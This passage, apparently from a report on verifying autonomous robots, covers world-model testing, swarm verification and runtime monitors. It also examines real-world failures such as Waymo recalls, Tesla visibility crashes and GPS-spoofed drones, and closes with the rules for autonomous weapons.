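The extra simulated objects came from a different library than the real ones, so the two sets were not strictly random draws from one collection. Badithela and colleagues removed simulated objects unlike any in the real set, but the simulator's average error may still differ between the two sets.

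This method suits ordinary success rates better than rare failures. Sixty real trials will almost never include a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, so they cannot show whether the simulator makes such failures too common or too rare.

### Testing robots in generated video

Building a conventional simulation takes a lot of work, because someone has to specify the shape, weight and friction of every object. Cloth and liquids are especially hard to simulate. In 2025 and 2026, many researchers turned instead to *world models*, neural networks that learn from video to predict what a robot's cameras will show after a given movement.

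In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team adapted the company's Veo video generator for a two-armed robot. Each test begins with one real image from each of the robot's four cameras and an instruction, such as to put a brown bar in a lunch bag. The robot's control policy chooses its next movements, Veo generates the images that would follow, and the policy responds to those images. This repeats for eight seconds of video, and then a person marks the attempt as a success or failure.

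The team used the world model to predict how well eight versions of a policy would perform on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and checked these and later predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. It also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce one policy's success more than a new background would, and that extra toys on the table would have the least effect.

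Researchers usually measure such agreement in two ways. The *Pearson correlation* is 1 if predicted and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. The *mean maximum rank violation* reflects how badly the world model misorders policies. For each policy, researchers find the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the model wrongly ranks above or below it. They then average these differences over all the policies. A score of zero means that the ranking is right.

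Neither measure shows whether the predicted success rates are right. Suppose three policies succeed 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time, and a world model predicts 40, 50 and 60. The correlation is 1 and the rank violation is zero, but an operator who requires at least 80 per cent would reject all three policies, including the two that qualify.

The direction of the error also varies. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they really were, although that comparison used only five real runs per policy and task. Badithela and colleagues suggest comparing world models with paired real trials, which could be used to correct a consistent error in either direction.

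*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which compared six policies in 90 sessions each, reported the closest match between predicted and real success rates, with a correlation of 0.983 and a rank violation of 0.002. However, the world model received each policy's whole sequence of movements in advance, so errors in the generated images could not affect those movements as they would in a closed loop, where the policy reacts to the images.

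### Where the generated physics goes wrong

World models are least reliable when the robot touches something. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that their model reproduced a robot arm's movements well but objects less well. In one Veo video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. *RoboWorld* (2026) shows scenes that stay stable until the robot makes contact, and then objects may fall apart or change shape.

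Some of these errors make failures look like successes. In *DreamTrue* (2026), an existing world model showed robots completing tasks after they had actually missed their grasp. A new training method reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although the predictions were compared with a conventional simulator, not a real robot.

Automatic scoring can add its own errors. Many teams judge the generated videos with a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. In *RoboWorld*, GPT-4o sometimes gave high marks to videos in which almost nothing moved. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares its automatic judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 48 real attempts, which separates the judge's mistakes from the world model's.

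A world model can also predict a policy's success rate accurately while getting its failures wrong. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares how policies fail in world models and in a conventional simulator. In one set of tasks, the world models mispredicted how often each type of failure happened by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, and even the model that predicted success rates best made errors of this size. The researchers also chose pairs of similar scenes where a small change made a policy much less successful. The world models underestimated the drop in success in 95 per cent of cases. This is a serious weakness, because operators need to know which conditions will make a reliable robot start to fail.

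A world model that predicts the performance of existing policies well may not do so for new ones. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a new policy may reach situations the world model handles badly, or may benefit from its errors. For example, if objects tend to jump into the gripper in generated video, a policy with a careless grasp will score too high. Developers who select policies by these scores would then favour the careless one.

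These errors matter less when testers use a world model to search for hazards, because a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to set up the scene for a real robot. The DeepMind team edited images to add dangers and looked for unsafe behaviour in the resulting videos. In the videos, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside when told to close the laptop. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

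## When the behaviour emerges among many robots

A robot that works well alone can fail when others share its space, because each robot is then part of the others' surroundings. Suppose two robots with the pull and push rules described earlier start at opposite ends of a corridor, and each heads for the far end. Either would get there alone, but together they stop 0.93 metres apart, where each robot's pull towards its goal cancels its push away from the other. A small random movement may not free them if the corridor is too narrow for them to pass. VIPARS's two-robot mission avoided such standoffs because the robots took turns to move.

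Adding robots can also make a group less accurate. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano modelled robots that should stop between 19 and 21 units along a track. Some have a sensor that is wrong by up to 2 units either way, with all five possible errors equally likely. When their reading reaches 20, these robots stop and signal the robots without sensors to stop too.

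At 18 units, a sensor has a 0.2 chance of reading 20. If each sensor takes one reading per unit, a robot that relies on a single sensor stops too early 20 per cent of the time. With seven sensors, the chance that at least one gives a false signal at 18 units is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79 per cent. Lomuscio and Pirovano found that the probability of stopping in the wrong place kept rising as they added robots. Waiting for signals from four of the seven sensors would reverse the effect, and the robot would stop too early only about 3 per cent of the time.

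### From one forager to a swarm

In *foraging*, a standard test task for swarms, robots search an area for items and carry them to a nest. Suppose a lone robot takes 60 seconds on average to find an item and 30 seconds to carry it home, so it delivers 40 items an hour. A *population model* drops the individual robots and tracks only how many are in each state. If S robots are searching and C are carrying, about S/60 find an item each second and C/30 deliver one:

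S′ = S − S/60 + C/30

C′ = C + S/60 − C/30

Here S′ and C′ are the numbers of searching and carrying robots one second later. They stop changing when S is twice C, so 30 robots settle at 20 searching and 10 carrying, and deliver 1,200 items an hour.

That figure ignores crowding. Suppose any two robots meet about once every 50 seconds. After a meeting, a robot turns away, and it resumes its task only when it has met no other robot for 5 seconds. In a swarm of n robots, each one has (n − 1)/50 meetings a second on average. If meetings happen at random, the share of time a robot spends working equals the chance that it has met nobody in the last 5 seconds, which is e^(−0.1(n − 1)). The swarm's hourly deliveries are therefore

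40 × n × e^(−0.1(n − 1))

| Robots | Items per hour, ignoring crowding | Items per hour, with crowding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 200 | 134 |
| 10 | 400 | 163 |
| 20 | 800 | 120 |
| 30 | 1,200 | 66 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 32 |

Ten robots deliver the most, although at any moment about six of them are avoiding each other. Forty robots deliver less than one robot alone.

Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, explain how to derive such equations directly from the robot's program. Their method requires that a robot's next state depend only on its present one, which they consider true of many behaviour-based robots. *Towards Swarm Calculus* (2012) also treats a swarm's performance as a balance between cooperation and interference, and fits a curve representing that balance to published foraging data. Fitting a curve requires results from swarms of several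 sizes, whereas equations derived from the program can predict performance before anyone builds the swarm.

### When averages mislead

Population models predict averages, which describe large groups better than small ones because random differences between robots tend to cancel out in a large group. Lerman and colleagues cite one study in which an averaged model of ants closely matched an exact model with as few as ten ants, and another in which an averaged model matched simulations of 16 to 24 robots. Even an accurate average doesn't show how much performance varies, which an operator may need to know. The ten foragers deliver an average of 2.7 items a minute, but if deliveries happen at random, about one minute in fifteen has none.

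The model also assumes that robots spread evenly over the floor, but foragers crowd around the nest because they all return to it. If ten robots spent all their time in half of the area, they would meet twice as often and deliver 66 items an hour instead of 163. *Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021) compared a foraging model with experiments and found good agreement for large swarms at constant density. In asymmetrical environments, its model followed the general trend but often mispredicted how many robots were avoiding each other or heading home.

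Averages are most misleading when robots fail together. Lerman and colleagues consider large departures from the average unlikely if robots act fairly independently on local information. But robots that share a wet floor or a radio channel are not independent. One robot's fault can also affect the others through the rules they follow. If robots are programmed to stay within radio range of one another, for example, they can leave behind one that fails completely, because it stops transmitting. But a robot whose wheels alone have failed keeps transmitting, and its neighbours may stay close to it instead of moving on.

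### Checking each robot or only the totals

Model checkers can cover every possible run instead of the average, but if they track each robot separately, they can handle only very small swarms. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments in which tracking robots separately was feasible only for fewer than four robots. Lomuscio and Pirovano's largest track model contained seven robots with sensors. It had 15.7 million states and took 16 minutes to build and check.

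Counting how many robots are in each state, instead of tracking each robot, makes the model much smaller. Thirty robots with three states each have about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations of states, but only 496 possible sets of counts. Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, used PRISM with such counts to check foraging swarms of 100 to 500 robots. Their robots search, grab food, deposit it, go home without food, or rest. The model also tracks the swarm's energy. Each delivery adds 250 units, while a robot uses 50 units per second when searching or grabbing, 4 when going home without food and 2 when resting.

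The researchers used PRISM to calculate the probability that the swarm would have at least its initial energy from 2,000 seconds onwards, and got 0.59. They let the number of robots and the probability of finding food vary over wide ranges, and once both are fixed, the equations determine the counts. The 0.59 therefore seems to be the share of settings in which the swarm maintains its energy, and is not the chance of success for any particular swarm. An operator would need to know which settings those are. In the team's simulations, the swarm gained energy when a searching robot had more than about a 0.5 chance of finding food each second.

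Konur and colleagues left out avoidance. Doing so in the example above would overestimate the output of 30 robots eighteenfold. They also rounded fractions of a robot to the nearest whole number. When 20 robots are searching in that example, an average of 0.33 robots find an item each second. A model that rounded this to zero at every step would predict that the swarm never finds anything. Counts of robots also can't be used to answer questions about an individual, such as whether a particular robot might never return.

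### Results for any number of robots

Operators may not know how many robots will take part, and some may break down during the mission. *Parameterised verification* tries to prove a property for every possible number of robots at once. One method, *counter abstraction*, models one or a few robots fully and, for the rest, records only which states contain at least one robot. With three states, there are seven possible records, whether the swarm has ten other robots or ten thousand.

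When one of the other robots moves from searching to carrying, this record does not show whether any searchers remain, so the model allows both possibilities. The model therefore covers everything a real swarm could do and some things it could not, like the enlarged sets in reachability analysis. If a property holds in the model, it holds for every swarm of at least a certain minimum size, but if it fails in the model, the result is inconclusive.

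The analyst can then look for a *cutoff*, a number of robots c such that the answer for c robots is also the answer for every larger swarm. It is then enough to check all sizes up to c. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) gives conditions that guarantee a cutoff. The robots must be identical and have a limited number of states, and each step must involve one robot, one robot and its environment, or all the robots at once. A swarm of c robots must also be able to reproduce the relevant behaviour of the abstract model, and extra robots must not block steps that all the robots take together.

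They applied the method to the *alpha algorithm*, a rule for keeping a swarm together by radio. A robot drives straight while it has enough neighbours in range. If it loses them, it turns around and drives back. When it regains contact, it turns 90 degrees left or right at random and continues. The researchers asked whether every robot is sure to keep regaining contact, however long the swarm runs.

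Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) found that one robot in a swarm of three could permanently lose contact with the others. All three start on the same square of a grid, then two go east and one goes west. The single robot loses contact, turns around and follows the others, but all three move at the same speed, so it stays two squares behind forever. The pair remain in contact and never turn back. Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested whether a larger swarm would solve the problem. Their tool found a cutoff of three in about nine minutes, which proved that the same failure can occur in every swarm of three or more. Checking one size at a time could not have proved this, and the tool ran out of time at seven robots when used that way.

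The proof shows that a robot can be lost but doesn't show how often this happens. If each robot picks one of four directions at random, the chance that one goes the opposite way from all the others is 19 per cent with three robots, but about 1 in 26,000 with ten. Robots can also become separated in other ways, so these are not total failure rates. The failure also depends on the robots moving at equal speeds, whereas real robots would gradually drift closer together or further apart. The model does not include collision avoidance.

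Some swarms have no cutoff, and the search for one may never end. The general problem is undecidable, partly because the number of robots in a state can act as a counter, like those in the two-counter machines described earlier, and a step that needs every robot can test whether a state is empty. Decidability can also depend on timing. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) showed that for robots moving around a ring with any number of positions, safety is decidable if the robots move in step, but undecidable in general if each moves at its own pace.

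Random behaviour makes the problem even harder. Lomuscio and Pirovano knew of no cutoff results for such systems, so they used counter abstraction alone. For one foraging rule, they proved that a swarm of any size has at most a 25 per cent chance of delivering food in fewer than four steps. This is an upper bound on the chance of success, but a performance guarantee needs a lower bound.

*Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano) relaxes the assumption that every robot works properly, and calculates the largest share of faulty members that a system of any size can tolerate. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends parameterised verification to members that contain neural networks.

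### AERoS and the cloakroom swarm

Developers who cannot prove everything about a swarm can still organise the evidence they have. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, propose a process for this, adapted from University of York guidance on machine learning. It has six stages:

1. Identify the hazards the swarm could create.
2. Turn them into measurable requirements for the whole swarm.
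3. Specify the data, test environments and measurements.
4. Design the individual robots' rules and test the resulting group behaviour.
5. Verify that this behaviour meets the requirements.
6. Install the rules on the real robots and test them in realistic conditions.

Developers can return to an earlier stage whenever they find a problem. The example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats at public events. One performance requirement is that the swarm must have fewer than one collision a day at over 0.5 metres per second when nothing is faulty. Adaptability requirements concern whether the swarm keeps moving. For instance, fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may be outside the delivery area and not have moved for over 10 seconds at any time. Other versions of these requirements cover faults, such as broken motors on half the wheels of half the robots.

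AERoS chooses a verification method to suit each requirement. It recommends physical or simulated tests for collisions caused by faulty wheels, because the motion of a robot with a faulty wheel is hard to model formally. It recommends probabilistic verification for the limit on stationary robots, because this method can calculate how long robots stay in each state.

Some of the requirements would be very hard to test. One limits the rise in high-impact collisions to less than 0.1 per cent when 10 per cent of the robots lose all communication. If the swarm normally has one such collision every two days, the limit is less than one extra collision in 2,000 days. By a rough calculation, detecting an increase that small would take about 25 million days of operation with the fault and as many without it.

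The 2023 paper checks most of its example requirements in simulation but leaves a worked example of the full process for later. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, test part of the cloakroom case, with five robots and three coat carriers in an arena 3.7 metres square. Robots must never enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one may be in the amber zone around it. Each trial lasted 200 seconds, and the team ran 1,000 in a simple simulator, 10 in a detailed one and 5 with real robots. They also used the simulation data to build population models for PRISM.

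The robots broke the red-zone rule at every level. In the model built from the simple simulator, a robot was in the red zone for 14 of the 200 seconds. The other results were much worse:

| Situation | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

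The simulations therefore revealed the problem but greatly underestimated it. The PRISM models contain averaged data from the same simulations, so their results are not independent confirmation. Even an exhaustive check of these models cannot find a failure that the averaging has removed.

The red-zone failure is also simple to explain, because the robots search at random and nothing in their program makes them avoid the exit. The zone covers about 11 per cent of the floor, so five robots spread evenly and independently would have at least one in it for about 91 of the 200 seconds. The real figure of 73 seconds is close to this, especially since starting on the opposite side would lower the figure. A single robot would also break the rule eventually, so this failure is little evidence of emergence among robots. The researchers suggest marking the exit with a Bluetooth beacon and programming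 the robots to stay away from it.

The limit on stationary robots depends more on the group. The model from the simple simulator broke this limit too, and its robots spent more time avoiding things than searching or carrying. But with five robots, one stationary robot is 20 per cent of the swarm, so the 10 per cent limit allows none, while a swarm of 50 could have four. The team did not test this requirement on the real robots.

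### Swarms and formations in 2026

In May 2026, almost 90 of about a thousand drones in a light show fell into Sydney's Darling Harbour. Mejias and Roberts (2026) report in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* that the failure has been attributed to radio interference. Drones in light shows generally follow preset paths instead of reacting to one another, so this shared fault was not necessarily emergent.

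The organisers could not have foreseen such an event from average losses. Suppose each of 1,000 drones independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling during a show. The average loss is one drone per show, and the chance of losing more than five is about 1 in 1,700. Now suppose that drones never fail individually, but interference brings down 90 in one show out of 90. The average loss is still one drone, but a safety plan for five falling drones would be badly inadequate.

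Military swarms are growing too. Karpenko (2026), summarising a *Times* report for the Russian news site Vesti, writes that at least six European companies have tested systems that let one person control 18 drones. American contractors have demonstrated networks of more than 100, and the Pentagon is working on a "swarm of swarms" with up to 500. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) describes a live-fire demonstration in November 2026 with coordinated drone strikes and uncrewed ground vehicles.

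These reports show what armed forces are trying, but they don't give the numbers of attempts and failures needed to calculate a success rate. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes the first formation flight by a new type of uncrewed combat aircraft, using software from Shield AI. By the zero-failure formula, one successful flight supports a lower bound of only 5 per cent on the success rate. Adding more aircraft to the formation would not add independent trials, because the aircraft share software, weather and radio conditions.

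## When the assumptions fail in the field

Even the modest 5 per cent bound for that formation flight applies only to flights in similar conditions with the same software. Every performance guarantee has a condition of this kind. It has the form "success is likely if assumption A holds", where A may cover the grip of the floor, the accuracy of the camera and the behaviour of people nearby. Operators want to know the chance of success whether or not A holds, and for that the guarantee gives only a lower limit:

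P(success) ≥ P(success | A) × P(A)

If the robot succeeds 99 per cent of the time when assumption A holds, and A holds on 90 per cent of missions, the lower bound on its overall success rate is 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.89. The true rate could be as high as 0.99, because the robot may also succeed on missions where A is false, which the analysis does not cover.

In this example, improving the robot so that 0.99 becomes 0.999 raises the limit only from 0.891 to 0.899, while raising P(A) from 0.90 to 0.95 raises it to 0.94. A usually consists of several assumptions, and their probabilities of failure can add up. If there are five and each holds on 98 per cent of missions, all five may hold together on as few as 90 per cent.

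If nobody knows P(A), the lower limit is zero, which is no use to the operators. They can sometimes check an assumption just before the mission, for instance by testing whether the floor is wet. If the assumption holds, the figure of 0.99 applies, but the assumption can still fail during the mission.

### Floodwater on a fast road

A vehicle's *operating conditions* are the environments for which its developers state a guarantee. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recall notice Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

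As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operating conditions, using weather controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This raises P(A), but only if Waymo knows in time where the water will be. In May, a storm flooded parts of Atlanta before the weather service had issued a flash flood advisory. Waymo suspended its service there after the downpour trapped an empty vehicle (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). A videographer for the local news outlet AJC got stuck three times during a ride that took two and a half hours instead of the usual 20 minutes (AJC, 2026). Waymo told the outlet that official alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring, but did not answer a question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main.

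Random trials would probably have missed this failure because it is rare. If one trip in 100,000 meets a flooded fast road, 10,000 test trips have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. A probabilistic model would have missed it too, unless the analyst had included flooded lanes among its states. A proof about the vehicle's decisions, like the one for the search robot in the collapsed building, might have exposed the failure, because the vehicle had detected the water. An analyst could have checked whether the vehicle ever enters a lane it has classified as possibly impassable, but only if someone had thought of that requirement.

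Roadworks and police officers can also change the usual conditions on a familiar road. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo's published crash comparison excludes freeways, so it could not have revealed the problem with closed lanes.

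### Glare, dust and a late warning

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) requires a human driver to watch the road, so it is not an unmanned system. It relies entirely on cameras and includes a monitor that should detect when their view is degraded and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne particles. In the crashes the investigators reviewed, the system either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact.

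Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also found that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA moved the investigation to a more detailed stage in March 2026 and was still seeking information from Tesla in July, as its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows.

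A camera system that rarely fails to detect the car ahead in clear images may fail to detect it in every image for several seconds when the sun is low. A table of perception errors, like the one for the Boeing taxiing system, would not show this kind of failure if engineers had collected the images in clear weather. Confidence intervals and proofs that use generated images have the same gap if their data come only from clear weather.

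### False positions over the Baltic

Satellite navigation signals are weak when they reach a receiver, so an enemy can drown them out with noise (*jamming*) or imitate them with false ones (*spoofing*). On 23 March 2026, a Ukrainian drone crashed in Lithuania during an attack on the Russian oil terminal at Primorsk. Two days later, others came down in Latvia and in Estonia, where one hit the chimney of a power plant. Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński judge that Russian electronic warfare probably sent the drones off course (*The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, 2026).

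Similar incidents followed. Meduza (2026) reports that two Ukrainian drones entered Latvia on 7 May and one struck an empty oil storage tank. On 19 May, a Romanian fighter shot down another over Estonia. Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) describes heavy electronic warfare at the time, including spoofing and jamming. The risk was already known, since TWZ's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War* quotes the head of Estonia's security service giving the same probable explanation for a drone that came down there in August 2025.

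A model like the one in VIPARS, which treats position errors as random noise, would greatly underestimate the effect of spoofing. Suppose a drone's satellite position is normally off by about 5 metres, in a different direction each second. Those errors largely cancel, and the drone stays near its route. Now suppose an enemy makes the reported position slide sideways by 1 metre per second. The drone steers the other way to keep the reported position on the route, and after an hour it is 3.6 kilometres off course, although its own log shows a nearly perfect flight.

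Past flights are of little help in estimating P(A), because an enemy may jam hardest around the most important targets. Analysts could instead assign no probabilities to the enemy's choices, as with the guard in the three-door example, and calculate the worst case. They would then have to assume some limits on what the enemy can do, because an enemy who can choose any false position can probably defeat any drone that relies on the signal.

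### People who learn how the vehicle behaves

In traffic simulations, such as those of Interstate 80, people usually behave as they did in past recordings. But people who share the road with a driverless vehicle learn how it behaves, and some exploit that behaviour.

Waymo started a limited service in Denver in September 2026. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026), which draws on reporting by the *Denver Post*, describes a man there who has been pulling his car in front of Waymo vehicles and placing traffic cones around them. The vehicles treat cones as marking an area they must not enter, so they stay where they are while he throws eggs at them, which he did seven times in October alone. No recording made before September could have shown how often this would happen, because the city had no Waymo service to provoke it. A search for failures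 could have found the trick if the testers had let the algorithm place cones, but it would not have predicted how often the trick would be used.

People also adapt to the way autonomous cars usually drive, which developers may later change. Waymo made its cars more assertive because passive ones disrupted traffic in San Francisco. WSJ's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a pedestrian who was still in a crosswalk when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front, which surprised him because he was used to more cautious cars. A simulation that exactly reproduces last year's pedestrians can therefore give wrong results for a new driving style, because those pedestrians had learned to expect the old one.

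### An update and the school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. Waymo's cars had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict the intentions of other road users. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the combination sometimes led a car waiting for a school bus to calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive past while the lights were still flashing.

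The feature had been there before without causing this behaviour, which emerged only when Waymo changed a different part of the program. Testing each part separately might well have missed it, and trials of the previous version would have missed it too. If that version had stopped correctly for 299 school buses in a row, testers could have claimed a success rate of at least 99 per cent, but only for that version. To apply the figure to the new software, they would have had to know that the change did not affect how the cars responded to school buses.

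Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem either, because it caused no collisions. Waymo found it by monitoring its cars on the road, starting with an incident on 22 September. The company knows of 12 police citations. It validated a fix and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

But incidents continued. The National Transportation Safety Board is examining cases in Austin from January 2026, according to its records. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not yet determined their causes, so they may involve a different fault.

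### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can't foresee every way an assumption might fail, but they can equip the vehicle to react when one does. In *runtime assurance*, a complex controller drives most of the time while a *runtime monitor* checks for danger. If the complex controller is about to take the vehicle out of a safe region, the monitor switches control to a simple controller that engineers have verified. The complex controller can be a large neural network that nobody can verify.

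Sha (2001) described this arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. One of his examples is the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the well-tried control laws of the older 747.

The monitor must switch early enough for the simple controller to succeed. The robot in the barrier-certificate example, at distance d from a wall and moving at speed v, had to stop at least 10 centimetres away. Suppose that a is now the most it can speed up, as well as slow down, each second. If the monitor checks every Δ seconds, the complex controller could accelerate until the next check. The robot would then have covered vΔ + ½aΔ² and reached a speed of v + aΔ, from which it still has to brake. The monitor therefore switches as soon as

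d < vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)²/(2a) + 0.1

At 1 metre per second, with a equal to 1 and 20 checks a second, the monitor switches to the simple controller 0.70 metres from the wall. With two checks a second, it has to switch at 1.85 metres, so in a narrow basement corridor the complex controller would hardly ever control the vehicle. For a vehicle with more complicated motion, engineers can use reachability analysis to find every state the complex controller could bring it to before the next check, and confirm that the simple controller could keep it safe starting from any of them.

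Runtime assurance reduces the assumptions behind the guarantee. The guarantee no longer depends on what the complex controller does, but it still depends on the brakes, the floor and the measurements of d and v.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on surveillance drones, both real and simulated. In the longest test, a simulated drone flew between random points for 104 hours and covered about 1,500 kilometres. The safe controllers took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times. Once the drone was well clear of danger, the monitor returned control to the complex controllers, which were in charge more than 96 per cent of the time.

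The drone still crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In each case the monitor had triggered the switch, but the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough, which violated an assumption of the safety proof. Desai and colleagues expected an operating system with guaranteed timing to prevent these crashes.

### What the reserve controller cannot do

Runtime assurance works only if a safe action exists. A ground robot on a level floor can usually stop, but a winged aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that halts in a fast lane may cause a collision. A drone that has lost its satellite signal may be unable to find its way home, and landing at once could put it down on a power plant.

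The monitor also often uses the same sensors as the controller it supervises. Suppose a complex controller gets into danger on 1 per cent of missions, and the monitor and simple controller together rescue 95 per cent of those. If the rescues fail at random, the chance of an accident falls to 0.05 per cent. But if half of the dangerous situations arise because glare has blinded the camera, and the monitor relies only on that camera, the chance can't fall below 0.5 per cent. A separate sensor such as radar would help more than a better monitor.

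A monitor also checks only the conditions that someone has written down. A collision monitor would not have stopped Waymo's cars from passing the school buses, because the cars hit nothing.

Finally, a safe vehicle may never complete its mission. The cars in Denver avoided the cones but made no progress. If the basement robot's simple controller stops it in front of a doorway whenever the gap looks too narrow, the robot will never hit the door frame but may never reach the container. An operator needs to know both the chance that the robot stays safe and the chance that it finishes, because adding a monitor can raise the first while lowering the second.

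### Recognising unfamiliar input

A monitor that measures the distance to a wall cannot detect whether the camera image resembles those the controller was trained on. Some systems therefore include a detector that scores how unfamiliar each image is and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. With a stricter threshold, the detector catches more unfamiliar images but raises more false alarms.

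The simplest detector of unfamiliar images uses the network's confidence in its own best guess. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2018) tests this detector on image classifiers, including one that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. On that network, with the threshold set so that 5 per cent of familiar images caused a false alarm, the detector missed 34.7 per cent of photographs from a different collection. The paper's improved detector, which alters each image slightly and rescales the network's scores to separate the two groups more clearly, missed 4.3 per cent.

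A robot that processes ten images a second with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will raise about 30 false alarms a minute. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, only about 2 per cent of the alarms will be genuine. Engineers can make the robot wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but successive images are similar, so false alarms tend to come in runs too.

A single check before each mission avoids that problem and makes it easier to see what a detector can contribute. Take the robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time when A holds, with A holding on 90 per cent of missions. Without a detector, up to 11 per cent of missions could fail. Now suppose the operators call off the mission whenever the detector raises an alarm, and its error rates are those of Liang and colleagues' improved version:

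| Outcome | Without a detector | With a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed successes | 89.1% | 84.6% |
| Failures, at most | 10.9% | 1.3% |
| Missions called off | 0% | 14.1% |

The detector cuts the possible failures by nearly 90%, but the robot completes fewer missions. That is a good tradeoff for a delivery robot that can try again tomorrow, though it may be a bad one in the basement, where calling off the mission leaves the virus in place.

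The table's figures also depend on the 4.3 per cent applying to whatever goes wrong in the field. Liang and colleagues took their unfamiliar images from other photograph collections, but a wet floor can look almost the same as a dry one, so it may be harder to detect. The Tesla investigation does not supply a better figure, because it covers only crashes, leaving out false alarms and the occasions when the monitor gave a timely warning.

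Some failures involve no unfamiliar input. Waymo's cars had encountered many school buses before the update, and the car in the flood had detected the water. A spoofed satellite position looks ordinary by itself, so the drone has to compare it with an independent estimate, such as one from its motion sensors. The errors in that estimate grow with time, so the comparison can miss a false position that drifts slowly enough.

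## What evidence authorities accept before deployment

Analysis, simulation and trials together cannot cover every way the assumptions behind a robot's design might fail, so authorities have to decide how much evidence is enough. They usually require some measurements, accept an argument about what cannot be measured, and rely on monitoring after deployment for the rest.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

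The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They apply to weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. They do not apply to unarmed vehicles, so they would not cover the basement robot. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this is a common belief.

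Developers must verify a weapon's hardware and software and test it in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. The directive requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", but specifies no method or pass mark for it. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, stays within the time and area its commander intended, and is robust against failure. Developers must also reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives.

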